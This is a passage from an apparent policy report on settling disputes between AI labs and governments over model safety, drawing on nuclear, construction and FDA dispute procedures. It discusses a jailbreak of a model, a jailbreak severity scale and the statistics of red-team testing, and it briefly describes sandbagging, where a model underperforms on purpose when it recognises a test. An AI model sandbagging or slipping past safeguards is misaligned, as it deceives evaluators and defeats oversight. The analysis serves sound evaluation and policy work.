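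The White House has no 21-day target for its own reviews of the NRC's draft rules. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House's regulatory office took 56 days to review a proposal on small reactors and 211 days to review one on fusion machines. Reviewing a whole rule should take longer than handling a single dissent. But an NRC expert cannot file a DPO against a change that the White House demands during a review, at least until the agency adopts the change as its own position.

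Protection from reprisal may be weaker too. The NRC's agreement with its staff union expressly barred retaliation against people who filed DPOs or non-concurrences. The NRC (2025) has removed references to the agreement from its directive on writing directives, citing a Trump order that excluded some agencies from the federal labour-relations system. The grievance route may still be open, but staff have less reason to rely on it. Trump also removed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in early 2025.

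The surveys up to 2017 are therefore a poor guide to how safe NRC staff now feel about dissenting, though none of this shows that anyone has used the new process to silence an expert. A new survey of filers would be more useful than another pair of timings.

### How the drug regulator does it

The NRC's *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) compared the agency's system for handling dissent with others, drawing mainly on a 2013 consultants' study of NASA, the air traffic arm of the Federal Aviation Administration, the FDA's drug centre and the drug company Pfizer. The Energy Department would have made a poor comparison because it modelled its system on the NRC's.

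The FDA's drug centre routes disputes through an ombudsman, an official who helps resolve complaints informally. Staff can take a dispute to the next level of management, and a decision-maker who rejects a recommendation must explain why in a memo. According to Harrison, the centre's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible. He recommended that the NRC appoint an ombudsman and be more open about how its own cases ended.

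It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from visibility, since Harrison doesn't describe a comparison group. But the idea is sensible, because seeing colleagues file objections, receive a serious answer and keep their jobs gives an employee better evidence than a promise in a directive.

### What a copy could do for AI

An AI testing body would probably be the most useful place to copy the non-concurrence process. Suppose a tester at CAISI found that a jailbreak gave attackers very little help, but a superior wanted to tell the commerce secretary that it was dangerous. Under rules like the NRC's, the advice would have to include the tester's objection. Officials could still ignore the objection, but they couldn't later claim they hadn't been told about it.

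Testers can file a non-concurrence as of right only if they had a role in writing, reviewing or approving the draft. If the secretary's staff wrote an export order without consulting the centre, its testers would have no such right. Commerce would therefore need a rule requiring the centre to review any order based on a claim about a model. A DPO could challenge the order afterwards, but only if the scheme covered the whole department's positions, not just the centre's.

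An AI lab could use the same procedure for its risk reports and launch decisions. An engineer who thought a safety test was too easy could attach an objection to the report before it went to the board. Outside evaluators such as METR could also use the file of staff objections to decide where to look first. The NRC's version would need two changes to be very useful here. Someone other than the head of the team that wrote the report should rule on the objections, and evaluators should receive the file even if the lab won't publish it.

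A lab could still launch the model over the objection. It might also pressure dissenters in ways that no directive would prevent, since dissenters may depend on the lab for shares as well as a salary. The NRC's experience suggests that many experts would stay silent even with formal protection.

These procedures give companies no standing, which is their most important limitation for a dispute like the one over Fable 5. A reactor owner can't file a DPO against the NRC, choose a panel member or appeal the result, and Anthropic couldn't either if the Commerce Department copied the procedures. If an internal objection had become public, it might have given Anthropic's lawyers useful evidence, but the company would still have needed another forum for its case.

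## Which procedures already produce binding technical decisions within weeks?

A British building firm can usually get a binding decision from an independent expert, called an adjudicator, in five to seven weeks, even if the other side would rather wait. An American drug company can ask a more senior FDA official to reconsider a decision against it, and often gets an answer in a month. Companies can start both procedures themselves, unlike the NRC's. But the FDA official works for the agency whose decision is in dispute, and British adjudicators mostly handle disputes about money.

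### How British adjudication works

A subcontractor that waits years for a court to settle a disputed bill may go bankrupt first. Parliament tried to prevent this with the *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996*, which brought in compulsory adjudication from 1998. Section 108 of the Act, headed *Right to refer disputes to adjudication*, sets out the timetable:

1. Either party to a construction contract can give notice of a dispute at any time, including while the work is going on.
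2. The contract must aim to have an adjudicator appointed, and the dispute in the adjudicator's hands, within seven days.
3. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide. The party that started the case can agree to 14 more, and any longer extension needs both parties' consent.
4. The decision binds both parties until a court, an arbitrator or their own agreement finally settles the dispute.

A powerful customer can't avoid adjudication by leaving it out of the contract. If the contract doesn't meet the Act's requirements, the *Scheme for Construction Contracts (England and Wales) Regulations 1998* supplies default rules. These let the adjudicator visit the site, carry out tests and appoint experts, so the adjudicator need not rely on what the parties choose to submit.

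If the parties can't agree on an adjudicator, a nominating body picks one from a list it already keeps. Most of these bodies are professional institutions for surveyors, engineers, architects or lawyers. The government does not choose the adjudicator or regulate the nominating bodies.

### Why courts enforce decisions that may be wrong

The Act would achieve little if the loser could refuse to pay by claiming that the adjudicator had made a mistake. The High Court dealt with this in 1999 in Macob v Morrison, the first important case under the Act. Morrison argued that the decision was invalid because the adjudicator had treated the company unfairly. The judge ordered Morrison to pay anyway. He reasoned that Parliament must have known the tight timetable would produce some injustice, and had accepted this because the loser could still have the whole dispute decided properly later.

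Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2000, was a harder test because the adjudicator's mistake was obvious. He had included money that the contract let Bouygues hold back until later, so he awarded a payment to Dahl-Jensen, a subcontractor that Bouygues had in fact overpaid. The court held that the decision was still binding because he had answered the right question, though wrongly. The decision would have had no force if he had answered a question that nobody had referred to him.

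But Dahl-Jensen was insolvent, and Bouygues might never have got its money back. The court therefore upheld the decision and suspended the payment.

### What the surveys found

Nazzini and Godhe (2024), in *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, surveyed ten nominating bodies and 166 people who work on adjudications. The bodies received 2,264 cases in the year to April 2024, the most on record. The individuals reported how long a typical case took after it reached the adjudicator:

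| Typical length | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Up to 28 days | 16% |
| 29 to 42 days | 48% |
| 43 to 75 days | 32% |
| More than 75 days | 4% |

These are people's impressions of typical cases, not measurements of all 2,264. They suggest that cases often take longer than 28 days. One London surveyor complained that no adjudicator seemed able to meet the 28-day limit, partly because adjudicators feared that a party refused more time would accuse them of unfairness.

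The adjudicator's own work takes much less than a month. Nazzini and Godhe estimate from typical fees and hourly rates that adjudicators spend between 34 and 47 hours on a case, about one working week. They presumably spend much of the rest of the month waiting for the parties' submissions and working on other cases. An adjudicator who worked on nothing else could probably finish sooner if the parties also responded quickly.

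Few losers seem to take their disputes further. Just over half of the respondents said that none of their disputes that year had gone on to court or arbitration, and another 18 per cent said that fewer than one in 20 had. This is good evidence that firms can tolerate the results, but weaker evidence that the results are right, because a full trial may cost more than the sum in dispute.

The court that handles most of these cases published 219 judgments on enforcement between October 2011 and the 2024 survey. It enforced 77 per cent of the decisions in full, enforced seven decisions in part and refused to enforce 43. Where enforcement failed, the adjudicator had lacked the authority to decide in 32 cases and had denied a party a fair hearing in 20, with some cases counted in both groups. These disputes were unusually bitter, since most losers comply and most cases that reach the court settle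 before judgment. Even so, the judges clearly check whether the adjudicator stuck to the question and heard both sides.

The earlier survey, *2022 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Kalisz, 2022), had a larger sample of 257 people, 44 of whom worked mainly as adjudicators, according to Kennedys' *The future of construction adjudication*. A summary in India Education Diary's *King's College London* called the system "robust and resilient" but noted concerns about bias. In their next report, in 2023, the researchers paid particular attention to what adjudicators should disclose about conflicts of interest.

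Formal complaints are rare. In the 2024 survey, seven nominating bodies with complaints procedures reported 12 complaints from 2,226 cases, and had upheld one. The low number is only weak evidence against the concerns, because a firm that may meet the same adjudicator again has a reason not to complain.

The survey also suggests that not all of the 2,264 cases were technical rulings. 63 per cent of respondents listed what the trade calls "smash and grab" claims among the most common kinds. In these claims, a contractor demands the full amount of a bill because the customer missed the deadline for disputing it. The adjudicator has to check notices and dates, but doesn't need to work out what the job was worth. Only 10 per cent listed claims about defective work, which are probably the closest construction equivalent to a dispute about whether a model is safe.

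### Appeals inside the FDA

The FDA's procedure deals with scientific disagreements more directly. A drug company can use it if, for example, the agency refuses to approve a drug or halts a clinical trial. Such a halt, known as a clinical hold, is a fairly close match for the June order against Fable 5.

Under FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), a company that disputes a decision must first ask the officials who made it to reconsider. If they refuse, the company can appeal to the next level of management, which aims to reply within 30 days. The appeal can use only the evidence the original officials saw. Even a new analysis of old data has to go back to them first, because it might have changed their minds.

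If the senior official meets the company, asks it to clarify something or consults outside experts, the 30 days start again when that step is over. The official can also bring in a full advisory committee, which takes longer.

*Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration* (Golden, 2020) reports how companies' appeals fared at the agency's main drug centre from 2003 to 2014. The median response took 30 days when a company appealed to one level of management, 211 days when it went up two levels and 256 days when it went up three. The centre granted 23 of the 140 appeals it reviewed, or 16 per cent. Of 29 appeals that went higher, only one completely overturned the decision below.

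The denials may partly reflect an agency backing its own staff. But Torrente and Kaur (2018), lawyers who handle these appeals for companies, argue in *Formal Dispute Resolution* that many denials are effectively wins for the company. In one of their cases, the company and the reviewers disagreed about how to handle missing trial data. The senior office rejected both methods and suggested a third. The drug passed under that method, and the FDA approved it without another trial, but the agency's statistics would count the appeal as denied.

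They report that seven of the nine products they worked on from 2015 to 2018 got an easier path to approval. They choose which appeals to take and have a service to sell, so other companies shouldn't expect the same success rate. The missing-data case still shows what a technical referee can do. A panel on Fable 5 might similarly have rejected both sides' evidence and named the test that would settle the dispute.

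The FDA's procedure is less independent than British adjudication because the judge is the boss of the person who made the decision. It also requires an official senior enough to hear the appeal. The June order came from the commerce secretary, and the only official above him was the president. A copy of the FDA's system would work better if a technical office such as CAISSI made the first finding, so that a more senior official could hear the appeal.

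### The panel that hardly ever meets

Medical device companies can also take scientific disputes with the FDA to the Medical Devices Dispute Resolution Panel, which the agency's device centre set up after Congress told the FDA in 1997 to provide for outside review. A company normally has to try the internal appeals first. The panel then hears the company and the FDA as opposing parties, though only panel members may ask questions. As Hogan Lovells explain, the panel makes a recommendation and the centre's director makes the final decision.

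The panel seems to have decided only three cases:

- In 2001 it voted 4 to 0 for Lifecore, whose gel was meant to prevent internal scarring after gynaecological surgery (BioWorld reported the vote).
- In December 2006 it backed the FDA's refusal to approve a heart device made by Acorn, according to MD+DI's *Rarely Used Panel Sides with FDA*.
- The following April it voted 5 to 0 against a catheter for irregular heartbeats, as The Gray Sheet's *FDA Dispute Panel Rebuffs Cardima's Catheter A-Fib Claims* reported.

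A fourth company, FzioMed, asked for a review of its spinal gel in November 2012. The FDA agreed and set a hearing for 10 June 2014, then canceled it (FDA's *OXIPLEX/SP Gel; FzioMed, Incorporated's Petition for Review* (2014)). The agency still lists the panel among its committees.

The reasons companies avoid it are unclear. A hearing 19 months after the request is little use to a firm with one product, and even if the firm wins, the FDA still makes the decision. Companies may also prefer not to publicly fight an agency that will judge their next device. An AI panel with the same design could easily be used just as rarely.

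After Lifecore won, the FDA approved its gel, but the company selling it withdrew it in 2003 after reports of pain and repeat operations. The withdrawal could not undo those operations, though the panel may have read the trial data correctly, because some problems appear only when many more people use a product.

### Where the speed comes from

A party can normally refer only one dispute at a time to a British adjudicator, and the FDA's senior officials work from a closed file. Both rules stop a case from growing. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, the largest nominating body in the survey, sets stricter limits for small claims. One of its procedures limits each submission to a single ring binder, and another allows no site visits and provides for a short decision in 14 days. Labs and governments would dislike a one-binder limit, but Amazon's report and Anthropic's comparison tests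 might well have fitted within it.

Deadlines work better when missing them has consequences. A British adjudicator who can't finish in time has to get an extension or resign. The FDA's 30-day deadline is only a goal, and the 30 days can restart for many reasons, which may be why single-level appeals took 57 days on average, even though the median was 30.

Both procedures also save weeks by having decision-makers ready before a dispute starts. The FDA's managers are already in their jobs, and the British bodies had 791 names on their lists in April 2024, though many people appear on more than one list. A body for AI disputes would have trouble matching this because so few AI experts have no ties to the labs. If it expected only a handful of disputes a year, it would probably have to pay its experts to stay available.

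The possibility of a later review matters as much as any of these, because it lets an adjudicator decide on incomplete evidence. British courts will hear the whole dispute again from the beginning. The FDA is stricter about its appeals, but a company with new data can go back to the original reviewers. An AI panel would also need to let parties return with new data, because the evidence changes so quickly. Anthropic built a new safeguard during the 18 days of the Fable 5 dispute, so a ruling on the old one could have been out of date when it arrived.

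Even the British timetable would have been too slow in June. If Anthropic had given notice on the night of the shutdown, the decision would have been due by 17 July, more than two weeks after Fable 5 came back. A 14-day procedure with an adjudicator already in place would have finished on 26 June.

### Money can be repaid

Nazzini and Godhe report talk of using adjudication in other industries. AI would be a difficult one, because British courts tolerate adjudicators' mistakes on the basis that the loser has a chance of getting its money back. The courts are more careful when that chance is poor. They suspended the payment in Bouygues, and today an insolvent firm generally has to provide security to enforce a decision if the other side has a serious claim against it.

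If a panel wrongly cleared a model, attackers would keep any exploits they had written with it. How much a later ruling could undo would depend on how the lab had released the model. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 within hours because it ran on servers the company controlled. If a lab has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies.

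Wrongly keeping a harmless model switched off also does damage, but most of it stops when the model is switched back on. A government could in principle compensate people for the rest, though nothing required it to in June.

The British rule therefore suits findings about a jailbreak better than decisions about release. Both sides could accept a finding until a fuller review, but whoever decides whether the model stays available in the meantime should consider that the finding may be wrong.

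### When the government is the other party

British ministries are already subject to 28-day adjudication in disputes over building contracts, because section 117 of the 1996 Act applies the procedure to the Crown. But a ministry in such a dispute is a customer, and the most it risks is overpaying temporarily. Parliament has never given adjudicators the power to decide, on the same timetable, whether a national security order is based on a mistake.

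The American statute behind the June order exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules under which companies challenge federal agencies in court. A builder with an adjudicator's decision can ask a judge to enforce it within weeks, but Anthropic would have had no obvious court to enforce one, and Congress would have to change the statute to provide one.

A contract might be quicker. Labs already sign agreements with the government on early access and testing, and these could name an adjudicator, a timetable and the kinds of claim that either side may refer. Building contracts provided for this kind of adjudication before Parliament made it compulsory. The clause would be weaker than the British Act, because an agency generally can't sign away powers that Congress gave it. Officials could still issue an order that contradicted the adjudicator, but they would be going back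 on a written agreement to accept the adjudicator's findings.

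## How can a panel test a disputed claim when much of the evidence is secret?

A contract could name an adjudicator and set a 14-day deadline, but the parties could easily spend those 14 days arguing about what to test. Nobody can test the claim "this model is too dangerous", so the lab and the government have to agree on a narrower claim, and on what each possible result would mean, before they see the result. They also have to let the adjudicator see evidence that one or both of them want to keep secret.

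### Turning an accusation into a test

A joint test protocol would need five parts. This is how the two sides might have filled them in for Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, with invented numbers:

| Part | What the two sides might have agreed |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | With Amazon's technique, this version of Fable 5 finds and exploits flaws that public models can't |
| Comparison | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and ordinary scanning software |
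| Tasks | 100 unpublished software flaws, half chosen by each side |
| Effort | The same number of attempts, computing budget, tools and human help for every model |
| Result | The government's claim stands if Fable 5 solves at least 15 more tasks than the best alternative. It fails if the gap is 5 or less. Anything between is undecided |

The thresholds in the last row come from the margin of error. If two models each solve about half of 100 tasks, the gap between them has a margin of about 14 tasks at 95 per cent confidence. A gap of 15 is therefore unlikely to be luck, and a gap of 5 makes a true advantage of 20 unlikely. A gap of 10 is consistent with either no true advantage or an advantage of 20. In that case, the panel should say that it doesn't know, and the burden of proof would decide the case.

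The choice of tasks matters most. The flaws in Anthropic's June tests were too easy for the tests to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Harder tasks would fix that, but the panel shouldn't pick the ones that Mythos 5 had already solved and its rivals hadn't. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so picking those tasks would build the government's answer into the test. Human experts should grade the difficulty instead.

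The wording of the claim can also change who wins. Anthropic later said Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block writing exploits, but to block finding flaws only when it is "high-uplift", meaning that other widely available models can't easily find the same flaws. By that standard, the safeguards failed in June when Fable 5 wrote exploit code for one flaw, even if older models could have written the same code. On the same evidence, the officials could have won a test of whether the safeguards held but lost a test of whether Fable 5 added to what other models could already do.

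### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The same post contains an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic has been developing with its Glasswing partners. A scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond the attacker's existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speedup for experts, with severe consequences |
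| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs great skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or as good as public |

The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which scorers can raise if they think the formula understates the danger but can't lower.

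Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the Log4j software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a lot and the rating would have been serious. The same finding today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. A government that restricted a model because of a CJS-3 jailbreak would also have reason to recheck the rating a few months later.

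Amazon's jailbreak would have been rated CJS-0 based on Anthropic's evidence, but near the top for both gain and breadth if, as officials said, it opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. The scale couldn't have settled which account was right, but using it would have made clear to both sides that they needed to measure capability gain.

Developers drafted the scale, and some of the choices suit them. The zero-gain rule turns Anthropic's main defence in June into a general principle. The rule is sensible for judging a single jailbreak, since blocking one source of help does little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But it also makes a lab's jailbreaks look less severe whenever a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Every lab could excuse its jailbreaks by citing the other labs' models while attackers' tools kept improving. A panel could guard against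 this by recording the jailbroken model's absolute capabilities as well as the gain.

The discoverability axis combines how hard a technique is to find with how many people know it. A jailbreak that took months to find and one that a trusted researcher found in an afternoon and kept quiet can both score zero. Amazon's discretion did not address the officials' fear that foreign adversaries would find the same technique. The scale would be better if it scored the two factors separately.

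Adding the scores could also give a middling total to a jailbreak that is hard to find and use but gives experts devastating help against one kind of target. Anthropic relies on the power to raise the level in such cases, and gives the example of a single output that reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software. The draft does not specify who would hold that power. If the government had held it in June, officials could have accepted every score and still declared the jailbreak critical. Whoever raises a level should have to give written reasons that a panel can review.

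The scale covers only cyberattacks, and no level on it requires anyone to withdraw a model.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a jailbreak has probability *p* of working on any one try. If the tries are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, when every try fails. If all 300 tries fail, for example, the test rules out only success rates above about 1 per cent at that confidence level.

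An attacker who makes enough attempts will probably get past a safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 attempts, it is about 95 per cent.

Testers who fail 300 times therefore can't rule out that an attacker who also makes 300 attempts would almost certainly get in. To show that someone with 100 attempts has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting in, they would need about 6,000 attempts, all of them failures. That is practical when software can generate and score the prompts, but not when a human expert has to spend an hour on each.

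A block rate also means little without the number of attempts behind it. If a safeguard stops 199 of 200 attempts, the measured rate is 99.5 per cent, but the true rate could be below 98 per cent. When one attempt gets through, testers need about 470 attempts to support a claim of 99 per cent, compared with about 300 when none do. A panel should ask for both counts before relying on a figure like the one Anthropic gave for its new classifier in June.

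All of this assumes that the tries are independent, and often they are not. Sending one prompt 300 times to a filter that always treats it the same way amounts to one try. Suppose testers send ten prompts 30 times each, and half of the variation in success comes from differences between prompts. Statisticians would divide 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.5, which gives the equivalent of about 19 independent tries. The upper limit on the success rate then rises from 1 per cent to around 15 per cent.

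Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a prompt that the filter will always block, and a lab that closes suspicious accounts may stop an attacker before 100 tries. But attackers learn from refusals, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. A panel would do best to report separate results for repeated prompts, new prompts and a skilled team that can adapt, each with account limits on and off.

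### Why failure to find a capability proves little

The formula estimates how often a particular method works, but a more skilled tester may have a more effective method. UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a short time, after 1,000 hours of bug hunting had produced none, which suggests that hours spent are a poor measure of how thoroughly a model has been tested.

A model that fails a test may still have the dangerous ability being tested. The tester may have phrased the task badly, given the model poor tools or stopped too soon. The model may also have refused, or done badly on purpose (known as sandbagging) because it recognised the test and had learned that a high score has consequences. Labs and governments can reduce these risks by testing a version without safeguards, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5, and by training a copy on similar problems to bring out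 any ability it already has.

It would also help to let the side that believes the model is dangerous choose some of the testers. If that side is the government and its own experts can't get the capability out of the model within the agreed budget, the government will find the result hard to dismiss. The panel should still report only that this team failed with this budget, since that doesn't prove the model lacks the capability.

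### Letting judges see secrets

Only one side can inspect classified tests such as EO 14409's benchmarks. Jake Taylor, a physicist who set up the Commerce Department's testing centre and now runs an AI company, wants the centre to publish a second tier of tests alongside the classified ones. One objection is that this would help people evade the tests. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, replies that the government publishes its cryptographic algorithms and gains trust by doing so.

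The comparison with encryption works for testing methods but not for test questions. A good encryption algorithm stays secure when everyone can read it, while a published exam soon ends up in a model's training data. The centre could publish the scoring rules, the error margins and some retired questions, and keep the live questions sealed. Experts from both sides could check a random sample of the live questions in private.

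The simplest way for a panel to test secret evidence is to use experts with security clearances, as the Office of Technology Assessment did when it sent Ashton Carter to hear about the X-ray laser. But the government decides who gets a clearance, so in a dispute with a lab it would have a veto over who judges the evidence. Clearing a pool of experts in advance, with nominees from both sides, would limit that veto and save weeks.

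Anthropic tried a less formal version in November 2026 with research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new encryption standards designed to survive quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that before publishing its results, the company showed them to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers. Outside cryptographers judged the work interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, reported that Yael Tauman Kalai of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed it wouldn't threaten today's encryption, and that a US government source called it theoretical. This is a good model for a confidential review, but it was an easy case because Anthropic wanted to publish and had itself said the results had no practical consequences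 for today's systems.

Secure hardware can protect a lab's model and an evaluator's questions from each other. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read. A test would go like this:

1. The lab and the evaluator read the test program and agree on what it may output, such as a single score.
2. The processor loads the program and produces a signed fingerprint of it.
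3. Each side checks the fingerprint. The lab then sends the key that decrypts the model's weights, and the evaluator sends the key to the questions.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases the rest.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has demonstrated this method with Anthropic and UK AISI, using a public model and public questions in place of secret ones. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but a frontier model needs many linked processors. The parties also have to trust the chipmaker and hope that nobody has found a way to read the sealed memory.

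A score alone would also leave some disputes unresolved. For example, it couldn't have shown how much of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's exercise came from the test setup. The panel would need a way to release selected transcripts to cleared reviewers. It would also need to compare the fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the model on sale, because a lab could otherwise submit a less dangerous copy.

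Another way to keep evidence secret is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Google used such proofs for a major quantum-computing result that it kept secret to prevent misuse, but Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secrecy backfired. Even a sound proof establishes only the exact statement it encodes, so the method is suitable for a claim about an algorithm but nearly useless for a claim that a model is safe.

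Whatever the judges see, the losing side and the public will need an unclassified summary. In American criminal courts, a 1980 law already lets prosecutors give the defendant a summary in place of a classified document if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence. Under that standard, the Commerce Department would have had to give Anthropic a written explanation in June, but not the NSA's own assessment.

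### The dispute over cryptography research

In December 2026, the government and the labs both held findings they would not publish. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs had told the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they would not publish their methods.

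*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. The administration asked the labs to pause it.

VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did, and that Anthropic's work has been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers who do this kind of sensitive work, and a right to see significant findings first. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. It was unclear whether the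 proposals would become formal rules.

The two sides' positions overlap. The labs' statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it.

The public summaries confused businesses and experts, as Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. On 2 December three government bodies, including the NSA, said that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA told operators of classified systems to change their encryption immediately, and called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", in a release quoted in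 Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Both statements can be true, since replacing encryption takes years and adversaries are already storing messages to decrypt later, but neither named an affected algorithm.

Other people tried to supply the missing information. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that the government or the labs had briefed, advised everyone to assume that the two most common families of web encryption were affected. A respected programmer inferred from the algorithms the NSA told operators to remove that the secret was an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used. The security writer Bruce Schneier relayed a source's claim that one of those curves was "broken", while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the advice. Soghoian (2026) collects these accounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and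 adds that, as he understands it, the people who know the facts have promised secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke.

Naming an algorithm shows attackers where to look, which is a good argument for vagueness. But the NSA's list of algorithms to remove had already given attackers a hint, without helping defenders judge how worried to be. A better summary would have given a rough range for the cost of an attack, identified who had checked the finding, and distinguished it from Anthropic's published lattice research. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government and independent cryptographers to be free to talk after a briefing. This makes sense because the NSA's codebreakers may benefit from weaknesses that NIST is supposed to fix.

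A panel could check much of this without seeing the labs' methods. It could create fresh secret keys and ask a lab to recover them. Nobody can guess a modern key, so one success would prove that the attack works. Judging a safeguard, by contrast, may take hundreds of tries. If a full attack needs too much computing power, the lab could break several smaller keys, and the panel could use the running times to estimate how fast the required computation grows with key size. Observers would have to monitor the computers, because a lab with enough machines could also recover a small key by trying every possibility.

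Anthropic's earlier, published findings show where this would work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a better attack on a weakened form of AES, a common cipher. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can check that it recovers keys. The AES result is only a speedup, which is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to check that the theorem means what people think it means. If the secret findings are of this kind, the panel would need cryptographers with security clearances.

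The case for the pause depends on another claim about uplift, that the pause keeps the discoveries from adversaries for a useful length of time. Two American labs found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, though nobody has said publicly whether the two labs found the same ones. A Reuters source said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

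A panel could give the same mathematical problems to the best publicly available models, including Chinese ones, on machines cut off from the internet. If one of them found a weakness on a modest budget, the case for holding back American researchers would be much weaker. If they all failed, the NSA could fairly say that the secret was safe from those models at that budget, but it would still know little about what a foreign lab could do with an unreleased model and far more computing power.

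## Should a model stay available while a dispute is open?

No neutral body ruled on the Fable 5 jailbreak, and none has judged the cryptography research that Anthropic has reportedly paused. An interim measure still took effect in both disputes.

An interim measure can matter more than the final ruling, even when there is one, because the ruling may not undo harm done during the wait. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, told a court that losing them was eroding its viability. A ruling for Anthropic months later would not have helped a customer that had already closed.

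### When to withdraw a model

Suppose that the danger claim has a probability *p* of being true. If it is true, each day the model stays up does expected harm *D*, after subtracting the good it does. If it is false, each day of withdrawal costs *C* in lost work and revenue. Leaving the model up then has an expected cost of *pD* a day, and withdrawing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Withdrawal is the cheaper mistake to risk when

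*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a day of needless withdrawal costs $10 million (*C*) and a day of leaving a dangerous model up costs $190 million (*D*). The threshold for withdrawal is then 10/200, or 5 per cent. If the probability that the claim is true (*p*) is 20 per cent, leaving the model up costs an expected $38 million a day and withdrawing it costs $8 million. Officials could therefore think the claim very probably false and still be right to withdraw the model, because *D* is 19 times *C*.

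The judge Richard Posner used the same inequality in a 1986 ruling on preliminary injunctions, which are orders that hold until a trial. American courts usually require more, including that the person seeking the injunction is likely to win. If a panel required a danger claim to be likely true before acting, it would leave this model available when the claim had a 20 per cent chance of being true.

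*p* has to be the probability of a claim that, if true, would make the model harmful. Every model can probably be jailbroken somehow, so if the existence of a jailbreak were enough, every model would have to be taken offline. News Times reported that Anthropic made a similar objection in June, arguing that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied across the industry. For Fable 5, *p* should have been the probability that the jailbreak gave attackers substantial help they couldn't get elsewhere.

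The interim order should also change as evidence arrives. Suppose that a comparison test shows no advantage over other models 90 per cent of the time when the claim is false, and 10 per cent of the time when it is true. If the test shows no advantage, *p*, the probability that the claim is true, falls from 20 per cent to about 2.7 per cent, and the model should become available again that day. If the test shows an advantage, *p* rises to about 69 per cent. One fairly good test can therefore justify reversing the interim order long before a final ruling is ready.

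### What a faster verdict is worth

With the same invented figures and *p* at 20 per cent, the expected cost of a withdrawal is $144 million if it lasts 18 days and $40 million if it lasts five. Resolving the dispute in five days saves an expected $104 million, but a hurried panel may miss a real danger.

Suppose that wrongly clearing a dangerous model costs $10 billion. The model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, so each percentage point that a faster review adds to the panel's chance of missing a real danger has an expected cost of $20 million. The faster review is worth it only if it adds less than 5.2 points. For example, if the panel would miss a real danger 5 per cent of the time after 18 days, its miss rate after five days would have to be below about 10 per cent.

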